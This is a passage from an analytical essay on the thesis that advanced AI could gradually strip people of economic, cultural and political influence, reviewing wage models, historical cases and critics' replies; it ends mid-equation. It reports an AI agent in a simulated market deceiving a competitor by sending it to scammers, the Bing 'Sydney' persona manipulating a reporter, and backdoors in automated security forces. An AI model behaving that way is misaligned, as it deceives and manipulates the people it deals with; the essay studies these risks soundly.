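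She examines Chile more closely. In 1859, rebels in the mining province of Atacama mobilized much of the local population against the central government, which defeated them with difficulty. One month after the war, President Manuel Montt told Congress that disorder was rooted in ignorance and that schools should correct the bad habits of the masses. The year before, he had mentioned primary schooling only briefly and with satisfaction. Congress, which had failed to pass a national schooling law in 1843 and 1849, passed one in 1860. When the government began to build schools under the law, it concentrated on Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26 percent fewer schools without the rebellion.

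The government built far fewer schools in neighboring Coquimbo, where it had defeated the rebels easily. Coquimbo also had copper and silver mines, so a government that wanted better workers should have expanded schooling there too. The schools were not a concession to the rebels either, because the rebels wanted the Church kept out of state affairs and the new curriculum required the teaching of Christian doctrine.

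Paglayan also reviews the explanations Kulveit and colleagues rely on. England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind the rest of Europe in primary schooling, while Prussia expanded its schools before it industrialized. Prussia's schooling law of 1763 came at the end of a war, but the king had approved similar plans in 1754, after a series of peasant rebellions. She does accept that the need for workers explains some later cases, including East Asia in the 1950s. This fits another example from Kulveit and colleagues, South Korea and Taiwan, where they say investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

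Overall, Paglayan's article weakens the argument it is cited to support. It does show that states depend on people, since rulers who could have ignored a revolt would have had no reason to build schools in response. But those rulers feared rebellion rather than the loss of workers, and they built schools to try to make people less likely to rebel. A state that depends on people may respond by serving them or by making them easier to govern, and the same school may serve either purpose.

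Paglayan notes that her cross-country estimate is causal only if no other shock affected the countries at war differently, which is a strong assumption. She also studies what rulers intended, not what schools achieved. Pupils taught to read so they could absorb a catechism could also read pamphlets. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book in the magazine Education Next, takes a kinder view of American schooling, in which learning obedience is a path to freedom.

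The case also shows a problem with defining alignment as giving people what they want. If schools succeed in teaching children to be content with little, institutions become better aligned by this definition without treating anyone better. The January version of the paper refers to implicit alignment with "human interests", while the ICML version refers to "human preferences", and in this case institutions can satisfy people's preferences without serving their interests. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want and reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That reply is reasonable, but it means that citizens' satisfaction is not sufficient evidence that a state serves them.

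### Being needed without having power

Slavery is the hardest case for the idea that institutions serve the people they need. In 1860, the United States held about four million people in slavery, and the cotton that most of them helped to grow made up more than half of the country's exports. Southern planters could not have done without their labor, but the law treated them as property, and patrols caught many of those who ran away. The patrols consisted of white men, so enslaved people got very little of the protection that officials' discretion might have given another group.

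Enslaved people did have some leverage. Owners could not prevent all slow work, sabotage and escape, and the Civil War made escape much easier. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, and their service strengthened the case for the constitutional amendments that, by 1870, had extended citizenship to Black Americans and the vote to Black men. Over the following decades, Southern states took the vote away from most of these men. Planters still needed Black workers to pick cotton, but federal troops no longer protected Black people's rights.

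Serfs were in a somewhat similar position. A lord needed their work, but they could not lawfully leave his land without his permission, so they could not bargain by threatening to work for someone who offered more.

The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, strengthened workers' position by making them scarce. It killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years. The survivors did much the same work as before, but landowners could no longer easily replace them. In 1349 and 1351, England's rulers tried by law to hold wages at their old level and to punish workers who left their employers. Landowners still bid against one another for workers, and by the middle of the fifteenth century an English laborer's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Serfdom gradually disappeared in England.

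The effects of labor scarcity after the plague varied by region. In much of eastern Europe, where land was plentiful and workers were few, lords bound peasants more tightly to their estates over the following centuries. When workers are scarce, employers have more reason both to pay them well and to stop them from leaving. Which happens depends on whether employers can act together, whether the state will enforce their rules, and whether workers have somewhere else to go. AI that could do most jobs would push wages in the opposite direction from the plague, because it would give employers a nearly unlimited supply of substitutes for workers.

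### Being cared for without being needed

Many people receive care although nobody needs their work. The clearest example is people with severe disabilities who will never do paid work. Rich democracies spend substantial tax revenue on their care. Children and retired people are weaker examples. A state may expect children to become workers and soldiers, though most parents would care for them anyway, and retired people vote, own savings and have a legal claim to pensions.

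Support for pensioners and disabled people is evidence that law and moral concern can protect people who have no economic value to anyone powerful. But the people who pay for that support are themselves needed, which makes the evidence less reassuring. Workers favor pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old. Disabled people have relatives and friends who work, vote and pay taxes. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, most people lose their leverage too, so there may be no large group of needed people to insist on care for the rest.

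Moral concern has also failed to protect people when a government valued them by their usefulness. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in 1940 and 1941, after preparing the public with propaganda about the cost of their care. Relatives and church leaders protested, and in August 1941 Hitler officially halted the program, although the killing continued less visibly. The protesters had moral reasons, but Hitler probably gave way partly because the regime needed the public's support in wartime.

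### What labor leverage requires

Labor leverage is the bargaining power people have because others need their work and could lose it. Planters needed enslaved workers, for example, but those workers had little leverage because the legal system kept them from leaving.

Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their work, by quitting, striking or moving elsewhere, and are scarce enough that an employer cannot easily replace them. They have more leverage when they organize. An employer can ignore one cleaner who stops work, but a hospital whose cleaners all stop will have to close wards. Employers can organize too, as England's landowners did when they wrote the wage laws, and then the outcome depends on which side stays more united.

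Law can strengthen people's leverage by protecting the right to quit and strike, or destroy it by returning runaway slaves to their owners. It also makes concessions last, because a right won when employers were desperate for workers can outlast the shortage. The history of Black voters in the South shows that such rights survive only if somebody with power enforces them.

Moral concern differs from leverage because it can protect people who have nothing to withhold. It also affects what leverage achieves, since a soldier who sympathizes with protesters is more likely to refuse to shoot them.

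The claim that institutions tend to serve the people they depend on is easier to defend in a weaker form. Dependence gives people a chance to make an institution serve them, and whether they can use that chance depends on the scarcity of their labor, their freedom to withhold it, their organization and the law. Labor-replacing AI would remove the scarcity first. Law and moral concern would remain for a time, but so far they have protected minorities whose work was not needed in societies that needed most of their members. The closest test on whole populations comes from states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' work and taxes less than other states do.

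## How people could lose influence over the economy

People influence the economy by working and by spending. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence would weaken if AI did nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people do, because most people can spend only what they earn.

### Who earns and who spends

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at 70 percent of GDP, which is roughly right, since the share has been close to 68 percent in recent years. Consumers were spending at a rate of $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share was less steady in the past. It was 81.8 percent in 1932, during the Depression, and 62.7 percent in 1941, as the country armed for war, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic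 product* (2025).

Labor's share of income has fallen in the US business sector outside farming. It was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company. This series leaves out government, so it doesn't directly contradict the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. Most of the decline came before today's AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports a fall of about 19 percent from a peak in 1960 and attributes it to globalization and automation, and later to the rise of a few dominant firms.

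Kulveit and colleagues worry that labor's share of income could fall toward zero. If machines did most of the work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income. Unless governments redistributed far more than they do now, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. People would also lose some influence over the money they still had, because companies would let AI choose investments and suppliers, and consumers would buy what AI recommended.

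Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to others, so people kept their influence over the economy. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do that part as well, which may leave people without more complex work to move to.

### Four pressures to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could lead companies to hand work and decisions to AI. One is competition, which the risk taxonomies of 2023 also described. They expect it to affect investment and supply decisions as well as routine work, because a company with strict human oversight would decide more slowly than its rivals, and perhaps worse.

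An industry can shift from human to machine work even if none of its existing companies does. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of how firms combine people and machines, describes two paths. On one, each firm gradually reduces its human share. On the other, the economy has already split into firms staffed only by people and firms run only by machines, and a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the human-only firms if it makes machine production cheaper. People could therefore lose work quickly even if AI improves slowly.

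The next pressure is that AI is easier to scale than human labor. Training a human specialist takes years, and the specialist's skills can't be copied to someone else. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on, use it around the clock and retrain it for another task. Investors can therefore expect a business that relies on AI to grow faster than one that has to recruit.

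Gaps in regulation make people still less competitive with AI. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and the state taxes what workers earn. Companies pay no payroll tax on a program, but liability and data-protection law do apply to software, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far in saying that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum". Even if a person and a program did the job equally well for the same price before these added costs, the program would cost less.

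The fourth pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, acts before AI can do the job. A student who expects software to translate contracts in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to do it, and a law firm has little reason to train her. Firms then have fewer new translators and need the software more. But a shortage of translators would raise their pay and attract some students back, so the cycle continues only if people expect automation soon enough to ignore the higher pay.

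All four pressures apply only if AI can do the work well enough to be worth buying. They explain why adoption would be hard to resist, but not how much human work AI will eventually be able to do.

### AI and incentives that are already harmful

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may be more effective than people at harmful activities that the economy already rewards. Markets have no built-in ethical limits. Human trafficking, for example, is widespread because customers pay for it.

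Suppose a lender earns more from late fees than from interest. Its employees could nudge customers into paying late, but some would feel sorry for a customer, a few would resign, and one might go to a newspaper. They would have time to try only a handful of approaches, whereas software could test thousands of reminder messages and keep the ones that produced the most late payments. The software's goal would match what the lender wants, which is more late fees. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, by contrast, the trouble starts when a measured target no longer matches what people wanted.

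A reader commenting on Kulveit's later essay *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) quotes a report on a simulated market in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. The agents often ask one another for help, and in earlier rounds they had tended to give it. But when a competitor asked the model Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, it gave the competitor contact details for scammers. This is one episode in a game, and a human trader might have done the same.

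If law and competition reward a company for serving its customers well, AI that pursues the reward more effectively will serve them better. The expected damage therefore depends on how many existing incentives are bad, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate.

### Why wages can rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises steadily, as computing power has.

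The share of tasks not yet automated therefore keeps falling, and the model's results depend mostly on how it falls. If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, the share reaches zero on a definite date. If complexity has no limit, some tasks always remain for people, though they may be a tiny fraction of the total.

Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks complement one another, so that more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. In a restaurant where machines cook and only people can wait tables, extra cooking machines are of little use without more waiters. Automation then pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second later.

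The turning point depends on how much capital there is. Labor stays scarce as long as

K / Φ > L / (1 − Φ)

where K is capital, L is labor and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. In words, each automated task has more capital behind it than each remaining task has labor. When this stops being true, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would earn.

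The table applies Korinek and Suh's output formula to an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labor and moderately strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Capital and general productivity are fixed. Output and wages are both 1 before any automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 percent |
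| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 percent |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 percent |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 percent |
| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks and fall back to their starting level at 91 percent, while there is still work that only people can do. Labor's share of output falls throughout, even while wages are rising.

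In reality, capital would not stay fixed. Automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises wages as long as there are human tasks for it to complement. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Their simulations begin with about 39 percent of tasks not yet automated, which reproduces a labor share of 66 percent, and follow four cases:

- If the remaining share shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise indefinitely.
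- If it reaches zero in 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before full automation.
- If it reaches zero in five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly automates a large part of the work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

The 5- and 20-year periods come from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level.

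Kulveit and colleagues borrow the shape of this curve for their own illustration. It matters to their argument because the same early rise occurs whether wages later collapse or keep growing, so good wages in the early years of automation are weak evidence of safety.

Two of the model's assumptions limit what it can show about influence. It has a single representative household, which supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so nobody is poorer than anybody else after the collapse. It also assumes that the basic tasks never change and that new occupations only recombine them. Korinek and Suh test some other assumptions. They find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, but that wages eventually fall even in the slow scenario if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals.

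### Routes to wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett uses that idea of fixed supply in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. He sees two ways for wages to fall below subsistence, by which he means the minimum a person needs to stay alive.

Wages could fall sooner if physical capital doesn't keep up with the number of AI workers. Barnett starts from a standard formula, Y = A × L^a × K^b, in which output Y depends on technology A, labor L and capital K. AGI that can replace any worker in effect increases L. With exponents of 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital, a 32-fold increase in labor cuts wages to a quarter if A and K stay the same. Factories, roads and railways may well grow more slowly than the number of AI workers, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the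 US railroad network would be a huge project. But AGI could also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett thinks it plausible that wages would rise for many years as a result.

He is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment cannot produce more land or energy and technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the economy returns to pre-industrial conditions, when growing populations on limited land kept wages near subsistence.

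If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the formula, and labor and capital grow a thousandfold on the same land without better technology, wages halve. But land becomes about 500 times more expensive, so the wage buys far less food if growing food takes as much land as before. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages up again. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

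Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These probabilities are his own judgment, because the formula gives only the direction of wages. He allows in them for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people may have income from investments, government or charity.

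Economists often reply that comparative advantage will keep people employed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how well the secretary is paid. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit adds that it works differently for a worker that can copy itself. If the lawyer is a program, a second copy can do the typing, so the secretary has to charge less than that copy costs to run. Below a certain wage, dealing with a slow human may cost an employer more than the human's work is worth.

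### Could human work stay complementary?

*AI and the Economy* (2026) disputes the premise that human work will disappear. It predicts that people will concentrate on judgment, leadership, interpersonal work and complex problem-solving, and become more productive by working with AI. It bases this prediction on history, in which technology has generally expanded economic opportunities in the long run, although the transitions have been slow and disruptive.

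In Korinek and Suh's terms, this assumes that many human tasks are very hard to automate. The historical record supports that only weakly, because past machines could not exercise judgment and nobody knows whether AI will be able to. There is better evidence that some customers value having a person do the work. A commenter on Kulveit's essay notes that artists still hire live models, although photographs have been available for well over a century. It is unclear how many people could live on such work.

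In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo separates work that growth depends on from supplementary work that growth can do without. In his model, computers eventually do all of the first kind and may leave some of the second to people. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the worker's output, but on average they stay above their level before AGI. Restrepo is more hopeful than Barnett about wages because growth in his model comes from expanding computing power and isn't limited by a shortage of land. In both models, however, labor's share of GDP approaches zero.

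### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Wages can rise while people's share of the economy vanishes, so Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though their absolute wealth may still grow. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

If an economy's yearly output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers can buy two thirds more than before, so by the usual measures they have done well. But all other income has grown from 40 to 900. Companies used to compete mainly for workers' money because workers received more than half of all income. Now that workers receive a tenth, a company deciding what to build has much more to gain from serving whoever receives the rest.

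In the same example, uneven price changes can lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose workers originally spent 20 of their 60 on food and housing, which need land and energy. Data center operators want the same land and energy and can pay more. If their bids raise the price of food and housing sevenfold, the same purchases cost 140, more than the workers' wages of 100. Entertainment and medicines might be almost free at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies could stop maintaining infrastructure that only people need once serving machines is more profitable.

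The example follows workers' income, which is only part of human influence. Some of the other 900 goes to people who own companies and land. They may include many of the workers, so capital income could partly replace wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off this way even as wages collapse, although they published it on the website of Mechanize, which works on automating labor.

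Humanity as a whole loses influence if AI systems decide how money is spent, either for owners who can no longer follow the decisions or for themselves. Kulveit's essay criticizes economists for assuming that every consumer is human. If AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, their purchases would count as consumption in the economic sense. Consumer spending could then stay at 70 percent of GDP while people bought very little of what the economy produced.

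One commenter replied that such possibilities do not undermine models that predict a shrinking labor share, and asked for examples of conclusions that fail. Two works by other economists were named in reply, and Korinek was praised as a central example of an economist who avoids the mistake. The objection is fair for wages, but it doesn't address who keeps the income from capital, because wage models generally take property rights for granted. Kulveit points out that a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and that enforcing it ultimately depends on the state's power and willingness to act.

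## How people could lose influence over culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument from the economy to the state, which enforces property rights, and to culture, which shapes what people want. They argue that both have stayed tolerable for people because they depend on people, and that AI would remove this dependence.

### Why ideas have needed living hosts

Cultural evolution researchers study how beliefs, customs and stories change as people copy them from one another. People alter what they copy, and some versions spread further than others, so culture meets the three conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks applied to AI systems. This selection favors whatever people copy most, even if it is false or bad for them.

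Until now, ideas have needed living people to pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States in the early nineteenth century, forbade sex, so they needed converts and adopted children to replace members who died. They had several thousand members at their peak, and only a handful remain.

A parasite that kills its host too quickly dies before it can reach another, and deadly habits face a similar limit. The limit is weak in both cases. Tobacco has killed people for centuries, but smoking has survived because smokers usually live long enough to teach it to others.

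AI could loosen even this weak limit. AI systems can write stories, songs and arguments, and they can choose which of them people see, as recommendation algorithms on social media already do. They can also be the audience, as when someone tries out an opinion on a chatbot instead of a friend, or when one program reads and answers what another wrote. The printing press and the radio changed how ideas traveled, but people still produced and received them. In *Memetic Capture* (2026), a workshop paper that builds on Kulveit and colleagues, Subramanyam Sahoo considers the loss of human conversation partners the most profound of these changes, because people develop and revise their values by talking to one another.

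When only people spread the idea that people should stop having children, the groups that accept it shrink, as the Shakers did. But software could write essays promoting the idea, recommend them and discuss them with readers, and companies could pay for this because the essays attract attention. The idea could then keep circulating however few children its readers have, even if no program has human extinction as a goal.

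Kulveit and colleagues add that culture could change much faster. People took years to learn to distrust chain letters and pyramid schemes, and software can produce and test new versions of a manipulative message far more quickly. Sahoo argues that training data overrepresents some languages and groups, so AI-generated culture would push smaller communities toward the dominant ones, leaving fewer distinct cultures to fall back on if one goes wrong.

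### The Sydney example

Kulveit and colleagues use the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023 as an example of a cultural pattern spreading between AI systems. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. It told one New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Nobody at Microsoft had programmed this behavior. Users tried to bring it out, and transcripts soon appeared in news articles and on social media, where companies collect text to train later models. Sahoo recounts that researchers then showed they could easily prompt other companies' models into behaving like Sydney.

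Sahoo writes that the training loop, not humans, spread the pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, in which users elicited the persona, journalists wrote about it and companies gathered the text. Microsoft also suppressed the persona within days by limiting the length of conversations. The case is good evidence that a pattern can pass between AI systems without anyone planning it, but poor evidence that such a pattern could last once people wanted to get rid of it, which the more alarming version of the argument requires.

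### People with money still choose what to consume

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that groups promoting an ideology hostile to humans would no longer fail for lack of members. But he expects people to keep their influence as consumers, provided that they still have most of the money. Even if AI produces nearly everything people read and watch, people will choose among the products. They have strong instincts against dying, so they are unlikely to pay for a culture hostile to their survival. Davidson also thinks people will learn from one another. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will imitate those who flourish.

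In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, that influence the political beliefs of very rich Americans. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control what shapes their preferences. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted that ownership would help much, since people already produce clickbait for money and the owners would often be shareholders in companies competing to produce the most effective clickbait.

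Another reader compared the situation to the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though he was hostile to its privileges. The reader suspected that the court would have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats, but there were none. AI would end this scarcity. If a side with only 1 percent of the resources could make its material nearly as engaging as the other side's, readers could choose the message they preferred, and most might prefer the one that favors humans.

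Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would simply drown out human interests. It applies less well to products that people like but that harm them slowly. Smokers had money and a free choice, but it took decades for the damage to become obvious enough that many of them quit. The argument also depends on people keeping their money, and the state has a large influence on whether they do.

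### Taxes

In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, mostly from people's work. A government that let its citizens become too sick or uneducated to work would soon run short of money. The need for this revenue has given ordinary people something to withhold, though it did not produce representation by itself.

If AI did nearly all the work, most tax revenue would have to come from the companies that owned it. A tax office could collect from a few dozen firms what it now collects from more than 150 million people. Those firms would gain the leverage that workers had lost, since they could threaten to move their data centers abroad. A government deciding whether to run a new power line to a housing estate or a data center would raise much more revenue by choosing the data center. It might still choose the housing estate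 because the residents vote, but their votes count only if people with power respect the result.

### Security forces

Rulers have needed large numbers of people to spy, make arrests and fight for them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. These people can refuse orders. When hardliners in the Soviet government attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days.

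Automating repression would remove its expense and the possibility that people refuse to carry it out. Software could read everyone's messages without informers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses robots and drones as soldiers and police, built to obey every command and put down any revolt.

Obedient machines would not make a dictator entirely safe, because somebody else might gain control of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists hidden backdoors, instructions that insiders plant in the software, and cyberattacks as ways this could happen. Cyberattacks are especially tempting because a successful attacker gains an army instead of only disabling one. The dictator would therefore still depend on the loyalty of a small group of engineers. Soldiers come from all over the country, so they are much more likely than those engineers to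 have relatives among the protesters.

This mechanism explains how most citizens could lose influence over the government, but not how its leaders could. Davidson calls the likely result power concentration, in which a few people keep control. Jedlička objects to an earlier step in the argument, saying that Kulveit and colleagues merely assume automated security forces would hold off a revolution.

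### The legal system

Laws have had to be simple enough for people to write, apply and obey. The people who apply them can also be lenient. A prosecutor can drop a case, a jury can acquit a defendant it thinks the law treats unfairly, and a bailiff can give a family another week to move out. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Laws could then become too complicated for people to follow, and citizens might need an AI system to find out what they had done wrong.

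Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who disputes the rent. Today this requires forms, a hearing and a bailiff, and may take months. With automated courts, a program could file the claim in the morning, another could decide it by noon, and an electronic lock could shut the tenant out that evening, with no one along the way able to hesitate.

Automation might also help the tenant, because a free program that argued the case well would be better than a lawyer the tenant couldn't afford. Davidson thinks many of the problems with oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests. Such a system would help the tenant win under existing rules, but if legislators no longer needed anything from tenants, it would do less to stop them from changing the rules in landlords' favor.

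*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a work of legal theory, describes the state itself as losing power. It argues that autonomous AI does not get its power from the law or the state, and that the state is sometimes involved only as a customer. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a state that still works effectively and comes to depend less on its citizens. Both could happen at once if governments bought systems that their own officials could not check, because they would gain power over the public and lose it to their suppliers.

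### Formal power and real power

Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep their formal authority over the state long after they lost the ability to direct it. Elections would continue and ministers would sign laws, but AI systems would prepare the options and carry out the decisions. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit compared this to the British monarchy. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. The modern tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from their customs officials, and the king now has practically no say in what it does.

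A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. In this reader's view, the closer analogy is AI systems taking over some countries by force while others surrender. Another reader pointed out that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, because wealthy lords could remove them.

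The comparison supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the power it once described. But it gives no reason to think that title holders would fail to notice their loss of power, and monarchs who noticed had armies to fight with. Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He compares insisting that humans make decisions to letting a 10-year-old make big ones, and thinks that capable AI on people's side could increase their effective control.

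### How the systems affect one another

People can use each system to correct the others. The campaign against the slave trade in Britain changed public opinion, then the law, and through the law the economy. Influence across systems can also do harm. In the twentieth century, tobacco companies spent their profits on advertising and research that made people doubt the dangers of smoking, which helped delay regulation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard this influence as neutral to human values, since it can spread what people want or what harms them, depending on who has it.

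Their claim that the systems reinforce one another follows from this. People who lose their income also lose the means to pay for campaigns and newspapers. They then have less influence on politics, which makes it harder to get laws that would restore their income. Sahoo thinks the spiral starts with culture, because culture forms the preferences by which people would judge the change. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but people may not notice that their tastes have changed.

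Sahoo says this has already begun, and that recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections within a decade. He cites only a 2014 work on algorithms as support, and researchers still disagree about how large such effects are. It would also be hard to test whether a culture had captured people without their noticing, since the theory would fit both contentment and complaints.

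Davidson asked why the three systems would not keep one another good, given that they start out fairly good. He argued that people with money would support a culture that valued them and vote for governments that protected their money. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that the systems are closely linked, but thought they could just as easily go wrong together. He worried most about the spread of ideas in favor of handing as much power as possible to AI. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could encourage such ideas, but he saw this as pressure to rely on misaligned AI and thought the interaction between systems added little.

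### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Repairing one system can place a heavier burden on another. The standard proposal for an economy without wages is to tax the profits of AI companies and give the money to citizens. Suppose wages come to 100 and all other income to 900, and the government taxes the 900 at 40 percent, raising 360. It pays 260 to citizens and spends 100 on everything else. Citizens now have 360 to spend instead of 100, which repairs the economic system by giving companies good reason to make what citizens want.

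A later government halves the payments, so citizens' income falls from 360 to 230. The government still collects 360 and has 130 more to spend on data centers or police. Companies as a group lose little, because they can sell to the government instead.

A government that lives on taxes from wages loses revenue if it mistreats workers. If wages are 60 and the tax rate is 25 percent, it collects 15. If it treats workers so badly that a fifth of them stop working, wages fall to 48 and its revenue falls to 12. The government that taxes AI saves money by mistreating its citizens. They get most of their income from the state, which no longer relies on them for revenue.

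Davidson was not convinced that dependence on the state would be new, since people's property and wages already depend on it. A co-author of the paper replied that wages limit the damage. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. After automation, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Governments do keep paying people whose work they don't need. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of why capitalism survives its crises, models one reason. In the model, a rich elite decides how much to redistribute, and everyone else decides whether to revolt. The elite gives just enough to make a revolt not worthwhile, so the threat of revolt sets the amount even though no revolt occurs. Promises the elite makes under threat are not credible once the threat has passed, unless people secure them through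 institutions such as the vote or constitutional rights. The study's main historical example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

Automated police would make a revolt less likely to succeed, so the elite in this game could offer less, or nothing if a revolt were hopeless. The model probably exaggerates the danger, because nobody in it gives anything out of concern for others. But it also shows why the three dependencies are worth considering together, since an automated army would remove one of the remaining reasons for a government to keep paying citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

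*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The taxes would help only if they stayed in force after that incentive was gone.

Davidson suggests a more durable arrangement in which the government uses taxes on AI to give everyone money, requires them to invest it, and lets them withdraw only the returns each year. This income would not depend on a new decision to redistribute every year. A hostile government would have to seize people's investments, which is more conspicuous than cutting a payment. The plan would still rely on courts and police to protect the investments.

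### Evidence for reinforcement

Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible ways that a loss of influence could spread from one system to another, but they do not estimate how strong the connections are. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that the strength matters a great deal. Let 1 stand for the influence people have over a system today and 0 for none. Suppose automation has halved people's influence over the economy to 0.5, while their influence over the state is still 1. Each year, influence over each system equals 80 percent of its previous value plus a fixed fraction of the influence over the other, up to a maximum of 1.

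| Fraction that carries over from the other system | Economy and state after one year | Economy and state after ten years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 and 0.88 | 0.45 and 0.45 | Both fall toward 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Both stay at 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 and 0.93 | 1 and 1 | Both recover fully |

In every row, the state at first helps the economy recover while the weakened economy drags the state down. Whether people end up with all their influence or none depends on a modest difference in how well influence over one system supports influence over the other. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes things worse. In the table, linked systems can also repair one another, and to that extent it supports his complaint.

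Several formal models from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labor income, which includes the pay of AI workers. In the model, human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so people's share collapses. However, the model assumes this fall in wages and covers only the economy.

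A second paper by Sahoo comes closer to modeling reinforcement. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), he argues that institutions neglect slow dangers in favor of visible crises, hand decisions to AI to cope with the crises, and so lose the ability to decide for themselves. His main equation is:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × D − α)

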